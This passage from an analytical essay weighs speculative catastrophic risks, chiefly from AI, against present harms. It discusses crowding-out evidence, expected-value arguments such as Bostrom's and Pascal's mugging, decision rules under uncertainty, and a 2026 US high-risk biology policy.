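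The weak point in Lucivero and colleagues' approach is their definition of plausibility. Following the study of rhetoric, they call a claim plausible if a particular audience finds it convincing. They know that audiences can be wrong and want to bring in more experts, more users and more history. But Tversky and Kahneman's forecasters were experts, and an added detail still made a scenario seem more likely to them. Neither Brey nor Lucivero and colleagues ask anyone to state a probability and score it later. Their questions are good for finding out what a scenario assumes, but they don't test whether the people answering them can predict well.

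### The same dispute over AI

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Soon afterwards the Center for AI Safety published a statement, signed by many leading researchers, that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Critics replied that AI was already doing harm. They pointed to its use by police against vulnerable groups, the growing power of a few technology companies, and societies' dependence on privately owned infrastructure.

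Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) apply Nordmann's criticism in a review of 81 academic papers on existential risk from AI. They found that many of the papers compare machines with people in misleading ways or assume that AI will become conscious. Calculated probabilities were very common, and the reviewers think these make guesses look objective. Almost none discussed the chips, money and politics that any future AI would depend on. The reviewers conclude that the feared futures are closer to "wishful worries", a historian's phrase for problems it would be nice to have, than to top priorities for policymakers.

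The criticism of the papers is often fair, but it doesn't apply to every scenario. AI 2027 covers data centres, revenue and rivalry with China at length, and its forecasts of computing power were among its best. The search also ended in September 2024, before much of the evidence that now matters appeared, such as AISI's tests and the incidents described to the Senate.

Nordmann suggested that ethicists could recognise reasonable extrapolations by checking whether somebody is already funding research motivated by the vision. In 2007 this test favoured new materials over immortality. Today several of the world's richest companies say openly that they are trying to build AI that surpasses people. By Nordmann's own test, their plans are a present concern, and ethicists can ask what the companies assume about control and who agreed to the risk, without first deciding whether the plans will succeed.

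### Evidence on crowding out

Bareis and colleagues write that resources spent on one future are "inevitably" lost to other futures or to present issues. This is true of a single researcher's time. For a whole society, it depends on the resource and whether the total is fixed, and they don't measure whether such a loss occurs.

The effect on public concern seems to be the only part of this question that anyone has tested well. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi describe three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They published their plans in advance. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a possible catastrophe, described its immediate effects on society, or stressed its benefits. They then rated how much various risks worried them.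 The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias. In every group, people worried much more about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

This is good evidence against the simplest version of the complaint, that a frightening story makes people worry less about other problems. It is weaker evidence about the effect of years of such stories, because participants saw only a few headlines. The finding also may not apply to funding, because people can worry about two problems at once, while money a foundation spends on one is no longer available for the other.

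Whether speculation diverts research money from present problems is harder to judge. Some ethics budgets are fixed, so funding one study leaves less for others. The Human Genome Project set aside 5 per cent of its budget for ethical, legal and social questions, much of it because of optimistic forecasts. In 1999 its director, Francis Collins, imagined that doctors would routinely tailor drugs to a patient's genes by 2010, which proved much too early. Even so, King and colleagues, who are critical of speculation, think the early ethical work helped people prepare suitable guidelines and laws. In 2008, for instance, the United States banned health insurers and employers from discriminating based on genetic information.

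King and colleagues give an example of one issue crowding out others. Debate over stem cells focused so heavily on the moral status of embryos that ethicists neglected informed consent and the exploitation of women who provide eggs. But scientists were already destroying embryos to obtain the cells, so the issue that took up the attention was a present one. Any sufficiently absorbing argument, speculative or not, can push others aside.

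Nobody appears to have shown that grants for work on AI catastrophe reduced funding for work on AI bias or surveillance. Much of the early money for catastrophic risk came from donors such as Open Philanthropy, who were looking for neglected dangers and might not have funded the other work instead. The academic literature on catastrophic risk was also small. Bareis and colleagues searched two large databases and found only 188 different papers before removing the irrelevant ones. Their search would have missed much of the technical research, but 188 papers is too few to suggest that the subject dominated university research.

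Better evidence of a trade-off comes from one government body. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and narrowed its work to serious risks such as cyberattacks, weapons and crime, leaving bias out. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, objected. But bias lost its place mostly to dangers that officials regarded as near, and politics may have mattered as much as any fear of extinction.

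Legislators' time is limited, and speculation can use some of it up. In 2017 the European Parliament considered whether the most advanced robots should one day count as "electronic persons", a status the EU never created. Critics of catastrophe scenarios most often cite California, whose legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024 to prevent catastrophic harm from very large AI models, including models that nobody had yet built. They complained that such bills distract lawmakers from immediate problems. But the same legislature also passed 17 other bills on generative AI, on subjects such as faked sexual images and deceptive election material, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in the month before he vetoed SB 1047.

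We can't know how many more laws on present harms the legislature would have passed without SB 1047, so the bill may have displaced some. In Congress, though, competition for time is a poor explanation for the lack of such laws. By the autumn of 2026 Congress was doing little about AI at all, and one law it had passed, the Take It Down Act of 2025, requires websites to remove sexual images published without consent, including those made with AI.

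## When should an unlikely scenario set priorities?

People often compare possible future dangers with existing problems by calculating expected values. The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability, so preventing an unlikely disaster can deserve more money than preventing a likely one if the unlikely disaster would be bad enough. This method works well when people know roughly how likely and how bad the disaster would be, but it can justify almost anything when both are guesses.

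### Counting lives

Suppose a danger has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing all 8 billion people now alive, and a programme would remove 1 per cent of that danger. The expected saving is

8,000,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 80,000 lives

If the programme costs $100 million, it saves lives at $1,250 each, less than the few thousand dollars per life that the best health charities need. If the chance of the danger is one in a million instead, the programme saves only 80 lives in expectation, at $1.25 million each. A rich country might still pay that much per life for road safety, but a donor could save far more people by buying malaria nets.

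Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, argued that such sums leave out most of what is at stake. He quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of humanity and one that kills everyone. Most people think the bigger difference is between peace and the war with survivors. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because survivors could rebuild and their descendants might live on Earth for another billion years.

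If Earth can support a billion people at a time for a billion years, and each lives about a century, there could be 10¹⁶ future lives. Reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point would then save 100 million lives in expectation. If people also settle other planets and future minds run on computers, Bostrom's estimate rises to at least 10⁵² lives. He concluded that anyone acting out of impersonal concern for humanity should, as a rule of thumb, maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. The table applies his figures to the programme above.

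| Whose lives count | Lives at stake | Expected saving if the danger is 1 in 1,000 | Expected saving if it is 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alive now | 8 billion | 80,000 | 80 |
| Everyone who could live on Earth | 10¹⁶ | 100 billion | 100 million |
| Everyone who could live anywhere, including on computers | 10⁵² | 10⁴⁷ | 10⁴⁴ |

If the danger is a thousand times less likely, each figure is a thousand times smaller, but choosing a different row can change the figure by a factor of about 10⁴². The result therefore depends almost entirely on guesses about how many people could live in the distant future.

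An arithmetic error in Bostrom's paper shows how little the numbers other than its estimate of 10⁵² lives affect the conclusion. Bostrom gave that estimate a 1 per cent chance of being right and said that lowering existential risk by one part in 10²⁰ would be a hundred billion times as valuable as a billion lives, or 10²⁰ lives. The multiplication, set out in a reader's query titled *help me understand this expected value calculation*, actually gives 10³⁰. Correcting the error makes the gain ten billion times larger but doesn't change his conclusion.

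The calculation also depends on Bostrom's stated moral assumptions that the value of lives can be added up and that a life counts equally whenever it occurs, even if the person will exist only because of what we do. Many philosophers deny that we have the same reason to create happy people as to save existing ones. Someone who agrees might use only the top row, where the probability of the danger matters a great deal.

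### Pascal's mugging

Yudkowsky named a problem about tiny probabilities and vast stakes "Pascal's mugging." A stranger asks you for $10 and threatens to use magic powers to kill an enormous number of people if you refuse. You are almost certain he is lying, but he can always name a number of victims large enough to outweigh your doubt, so expected-value reasoning seems to require you to pay. The name refers to Blaise Pascal's argument that people should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite.

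Critics say that the case for existential-risk work has the same form. *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015), a post on Alexander's earlier blog, agreed that such arguments are very shaky but replied that the AI risk movement doesn't depend on them or use them very often. It is right that the movement doesn't depend on them. Carlsmith puts the chance of an AI catastrophe above 10 per cent, and even the superforecasters' median for extinction, 0.38 per cent, is about 1 in 260. These estimates may be wrong, but they are too high for an objection to tiny probabilities to apply. Bostrom did use tiny probabilities, though, in one of the field's best-known papers.

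The objection has more force against individual actions, because a likely danger can still be very hard to prevent. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and Will MacAskill suggested that $1 billion of targeted spending has at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting an existential catastrophe from AI. At that rate, a $1,000 donation has a 1 in 100 billion chance. They compared the 1 in 100,000 chance with wearing a seat belt on a 500-mile drive, which nobody calls fanatical even though it guards against only a one in a million risk of death.

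It seems better to judge the whole programme than a single donation, since otherwise hardly any taxpayer's contribution to anything would be worthwhile. Greaves and MacAskill's figure, which is a guess, gives $1 billion of spending a 1 in 100,000 chance of saving everyone alive today. That is 80,000 lives saved in expectation, at $12,500 each. This would be a good investment for a government even if future people don't count, though a donor could save lives for less by funding malaria nets.

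Some people would ignore probabilities below a threshold. In *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2025) lists several proposed thresholds: around 1 in 100,000 (the Marquis de Condorcet), 1 in a million (Émile Borel) and 5 in 10¹⁶ (Bradley Monton). Under Condorcet's threshold, the driver needn't bother with the seat belt, while under Monton's, many very speculative projects would still count. It is hard to see a principled reason for choosing any of these numbers.

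### Shrinking weak estimates

Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed a different remedy. In GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011), he argued that people should adjust a rough estimate towards what they would have expected before they saw it. He gave the example of a beer-ranking website that adds ten imaginary average reviews, each scoring 3.66 out of 5, to every beer's real ones. A beer with three perfect reviews therefore scores 3.97 and ranks below one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75, which scores 4.70.

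Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, worked out the mathematics for estimates of how much good a charity does. Suppose the donor's prior (their expectation before seeing the estimate) and the estimate's error both follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If the prior has mean m₀ and standard deviation s₀ (a measure of spread), and the estimate has mean m₁ and standard deviation s₁, then the adjusted estimate is

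(m₀/s₀² + m₁/s₁²) / (1/s₀² + 1/s₁²)

Suppose a donor's experience is that a grant of a certain size does about 1 unit of good, with a standard deviation of 1. A new charity's calculation promises 100 units, but it is so rough that its standard deviation is also 100. The adjusted estimate is

(1/1 + 100/10,000) / (1/1 + 1/10,000) ≈ 1.01

The estimate of 100 units has hardly changed what the donor should expect. If better research reduced the estimate's standard deviation to 10, the donor should expect about 2 units. With a standard deviation of 1, the donor should expect 50.5.

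The same formula applies to the mugger's claims. If the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a claim of X units has an error as large as X, the adjusted value is X/(X² + 1). A claim of 10 units is then worth about 0.1, and a claim of 1,000 units about 0.001, so the mugger gains nothing by naming a bigger number. Karnofsky contrasted this with the common practice of allowing a 99.99 per cent chance that an estimate is worthless, which, despite seeming cautious, still lets the adjusted value grow in proportion to X.

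Toby Ord, who had co-written *Probing the Improbable*, replied in the comments. He agreed that people should adjust estimates towards a prior, but saw this as part of calculating expected value correctly, not as an objection to using it. He denied that the prior follows a bell curve in cases like the mugger's. A bell curve with a mean and standard deviation of 1 makes a value of 100 practically impossible, but real projects vary much more than that. The campaign that eradicated smallpox, for example, cost around $300 million and has saved tens of millions of lives.

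Suppose instead that one grant in 1,000 does 100 units of good and the rest do 1. If an outstanding grant is five times as likely as an ordinary one to look this promising in a rough calculation, the result raises the chance that the grant is outstanding from 0.1 to about 0.5 per cent, and its expected good from about 1.1 to about 1.5 units. That is still far below 100, but the gain is about 40 times the gain under the bell curve. How far to shrink an estimate therefore depends on the assumed shape of the prior, which is hard to justify for a new kind of danger.

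Karnofsky admitted that he usually couldn't put numbers on his prior, and he relied more on rules of thumb. One was "The more action is asked of me, the more evidence I require." Another was to trust conclusions that several unrelated arguments support. Ord's objection doesn't undermine these rules. They exclude projects whose only argument is the size of the stakes. They still allow work on AI, since Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky later helped lead, became one of the largest funders of that work.

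### When the future is dangerous anyway

In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad argues that greater danger to humanity often lowers the astronomical value Bostrom saw in reducing it, though the opposite seems natural. If humanity survives one danger and another will probably destroy it a century later, escaping the first gains only about a century.

His simplest model gives every century of human life the same value, *v*, and the same chance of extinction, *r*. If humanity survives this century, the expected value of this century and all later ones is

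v + v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + ... = v/r

Now suppose that a programme removes a fraction *f* of this century's risk. It raises the chance of survival by *f* × *r*, so its value is

f × r × v/r = f × v

Removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth a tenth of a century of human life, whether the risk is 20 per cent or 0.1 per cent. That is still a great deal, but far less than 10¹⁶ lives. A programme that removes a given number of percentage points is worth less when the risk is high, because survival is worth only five centuries at a risk of 20 per cent but 1,000 centuries at 0.1 per cent.

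Thorstad also tried more generous assumptions. If the risk started at 20 per cent and a programme could cut it by a tenth in every future century, the programme would be worth only five-ninths of a century. If future centuries became rapidly more valuable, with the tenth worth 100 times the first, for example, removing a tenth of this century's risk would be worth 4.5 centuries.

The answer changes if the danger is temporary. The astronomer Carl Sagan described a "time of perils", in which a civilisation has learned to destroy itself but not yet how to avoid doing so. In the table, the assumed risk is 20 per cent per century during this period and lower afterwards. The table shows the value, in centuries of human life, of cutting this century's risk by a tenth.

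| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk of 1% per century | Later risk of 0.1% | Later risk of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 1.6 | 16 | 160 |
| 10 centuries | 0.4 | 2.8 | 26.9 |
| 50 centuries | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

(A sentence in the paper gives 160 for a later risk of 0.1 per cent, but its formula and table give 16.)

Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20 per cent chance of dying every day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. It makes sense for the first to spend heavily on surviving. The second will almost certainly die anyway and might do better to enjoy the time left. Thorstad doubts that humanity's danger will end soon, because later technologies will probably be even more powerful. But he sets aside the important argument that advanced AI might end the danger by managing the remaining risks.

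The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell replied that the time of perils can matter even if it is unlikely. A 1 per cent credence in the most favourable case in the table adds 1.6 centuries to the expected value, 16 times what the simple model gives. Thorstad answered that nobody is entitled to start from 1 per cent. The favourable case requires that risk is very high now, that it will fall at least ten-thousandfold within a few centuries, and that it will then stay low for perhaps a million years. Anyone can invent futures with enormous stakes, such as one in which a dictator tortures everybody for a very long time. Most of these futures must have tiny probabilities, since they can't all come true.

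Yetter-Chappell is right that showing a hypothesis to be probably false isn't enough to dismiss it when so much depends on it, but Thorstad is also right that giving it a probability of 1 per cent requires an argument. With the numbers in the table, the favourable case outweighs the simple model only if its probability is above about 1 in 1,600. To settle whether it is, they would need evidence about whether a civilisation can become safe and stay safe. A government that wants to save the people alive now doesn't need to answer that question.

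### Whose priorities?

Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, object to how researchers decide what counts as an existential risk. They argue that a "techno-utopian approach" dominates the field. This approach measures a catastrophe by the value that an advanced future civilisation would lose, and draws on utilitarianism, hopes of transforming humans through technology, and a strong concern for the distant future. In the 2024 version, they describe this approach as unrepresentative of most people's values and close to the interests of elites who contribute to the risks.

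Cremer and Kemp also point out how much the field depends on a few donors. By December 2021, Open Philanthropy alone had given $196 million for work on potential risks from AI and $99 million for biosecurity. They warn that the field's methods may even increase harm, and they want a wider range of definitions, tools and frameworks.

Some defenders reply that this is ordinary specialisation. People who care greatly about the distant future are common in this small field and rare in most others, so they may only be studying what others neglect. This defence is reasonable when donors spend their own money on studying a danger. It is weaker when the same people advise governments to restrict what everyone else may do, because the burden then falls on others. The criticism also doesn't show that the dangers are small. Cremer and Kemp themselves call the study of global catastrophes vital, and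 people can object to the death of 8 billion people without holding utopian values.

### Rules for people who disagree about the probability

Governments often have to act before people agree on how likely a danger is. One approach is the precautionary principle. Under the version in the United Nations' Rio Declaration of 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. A stricter version forbids a technology until somebody proves it safe. Bostrom gives an example that supports some precaution. If you can't tell whether a cave contains a hungry lion, the cave is unsafe for you, even if it turns out to be empty.

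The strict version is hard to apply when every choice is risky. A ban on research into viruses might prevent a laboratory accident, but it might also delay a vaccine, and nobody can prove either choice safe. *The need for a new narrative*, a paper for the United Nations' disaster-risk office, argues that governments shouldn't trade existential risks off against other objectives at all. Taken literally, this would require unlimited spending on even the smallest such risk, and it wouldn't help governments choose when reducing one existential risk increases another. Choosing the option with the least bad worst case doesn't help either. Bostrom notes that extinction is possible whatever we do, so following this rule would mean assuming that it is coming and enjoying the time left.

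Robust decision making, a method that RAND researchers developed, begins with the available policies instead of a forecast. Analysts test each policy against many possible futures, find the conditions in which it fails, and revise it. They look for a policy that does reasonably well in most of the futures, even if it isn't the best in any of them. Analysts still have to judge which futures to include, because including enough far-fetched disasters can make any policy look inadequate.

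Policies that help in many scenarios tend to do well by this method. Bostrom recommended building up reserves and humanity's general ability to respond to new dangers. Masks and good ventilation, for example, should reduce the spread of influenza, an engineered virus or a mirror bacterium, because a filter works whether a microbe's molecules are left-handed or right-handed. But general measures may still be too weak against the worst danger on the list.

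Governments can also pay for information. This is worthwhile only if some possible result would change what they do, so it helps to decide in advance how to act on each result. People who disagree about a danger can often agree on such a commitment, since each side expects the test to prove it right. But tests can miss a real danger, and those who made the commitment may look for reasons to abandon it when it becomes expensive.

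Waiting for more information can make a technology harder to control. The British scholar David Collingridge described this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in 1980. A technology is easy to control early on, but nobody yet knows enough about its effects to decide how. By the time the effects are clear, companies, jobs and habits depend on it, and changing course is slow and expensive. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein et al., 2026) estimates that scientists might be able to create mirror life in 10 to 30 years. Banning it now would put nobody out of business, but the evidence about its dangers is indirect. There is much more evidence about the dangers of AI, but a ban would cost an existing industry money.

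### Funding research and banning a technology

An invented example shows why these two decisions require different amounts of evidence. Suppose a disaster would cost $1 trillion, and a ban on the technology would certainly prevent it but would also cost $50 billion in lost benefits. A research programme costs $1 billion. If the danger is real, the research detects it nine times out of ten, early enough for a ban, and it never raises a false alarm. If *p* is the probability that the danger is real, the expected costs in billions of dollars are:

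| Policy | Expected cost | Cheapest when *p* is |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1,000*p* | below 0.12% |
| Fund research, and ban the technology if it finds the danger | 1 + 145*p* | between 0.12% and 34% |
| Ban the technology now | 50 | above 34% |

(The 145 comes from a 90 per cent chance of paying $50 billion for the ban and a 10 per cent chance of losing $1 trillion.) Someone who puts the probability of the danger at 1 per cent and someone who puts it at 30 per cent should therefore both support the research. The probability needed to justify an immediate ban is almost 300 times the probability needed to justify research.

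The range shrinks if the research is less reliable. If it detects a real danger only half the time, research is the best choice when the danger's probability is between about 0.2 and 9 per cent. For much smaller probabilities, the table doesn't support the mugger's argument. A danger with a one in a billion chance has an expected cost of $1,000, so a billion-dollar study of it would waste money.

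The example also assumes that the disaster can't happen before the results arrive. Suppose instead that the research takes five years and that the danger, if real, has a 50 per cent chance of striking in that time. A government could then ban the technology for those five years, at a cost of $10 billion, and lift the ban if the research finds nothing. With these numbers, the temporary ban is the cheapest policy if the chance that the danger is real is between about 2 and 27 per cent. A government can therefore accept weaker evidence for a restriction that it can reverse, particularly if the harm would be permanent. But it should consider how hard the restriction would be to reverse, since scientists may have moved to other fields and officials seldom like to admit that a ban was unnecessary.

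Research into a possible disaster can also make that disaster more likely. Looking for asteroids with telescopes endangers nobody, but Thorstad reports that some leading writers on existential risk oppose research into deflecting them, because people who can push an asteroid away from Earth could also push one towards it. Likewise, building a mirror bacterium to find out whether it is dangerous would create the danger. A funder should therefore ask whether a study would make the disaster more likely, as well as what it costs.

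### A test case from 2026

The U.S. government's policy on high-risk biology, which ended federal funding for creating mirror organisms, contains several decisions of this kind. According to *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026), the policy replaces rules based on a limited list of microbes with rules based on the possible consequences of the research.

| Research | Federal rule | Main cost if the danger is small |
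|---|---|---|
| Creating mirror organisms | No funding | Loss of an organism that nobody has built |
| Making existing microbes more dangerous | No funding | Less knowledge for fighting outbreaks |
| Work that might make them more dangerous | Funding only after independent review | Delay |
| Designing organisms on a computer | Mostly allowed, while officials monitor the field | Very little |

The decision to ban mirror organisms was reasonable even though nobody knows how likely the danger is, because the ban has few drawbacks and is easy to reverse. A ban on mirror ribosomes would need stronger evidence, because it could make some medicines harder to produce.

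The case for the wider ban is less clear, given the objection that it will make outbreaks harder to fight. It covers experiments with a substantial risk of making a microbe resist treatment or spread more easily, if this could seriously harm society. Some could cause a pandemic, but others could help scientists recognise a dangerous strain early. Because a complete ban would stop work that people already do, the government should have stronger evidence for it than it needed for the ban on mirror organisms.

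The review procedure suits such mixed cases better. An independent body should advise on each proposal within about 90 days, and officials can ask for a faster review in an emergency. The policy also requires scientists to stop at once and report within 24 hours if their project turns out to be the kind of research the government has banned. Scientists have a reason not to notice, since reporting may end the project. The government tries to counter this with penalties and by letting reviewers audit up to a quarter of the proposals that scientists declared posed no such risk.

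For AI in biology, the government chose to gather information. According to Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026), the White House science office will bring agencies together to monitor the field, but the policy doesn't call for a ban on using AI in hazardous projects. Scientists may use computer models to design new organisms unless the work involves a foreign country, institution or person on a list of concern. The other rules cover building a dangerous design with federal money.

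This is a sensible response to an uncertain danger, since the same models help design medicines. But the effects of waiting are hard to reverse, because people can keep copying a model or design once it is published. The monitoring group should therefore decide now which findings would justify restrictions, such as a controlled test showing that a model helps novices make a dangerous virus, and how quickly agencies would have to act on them.
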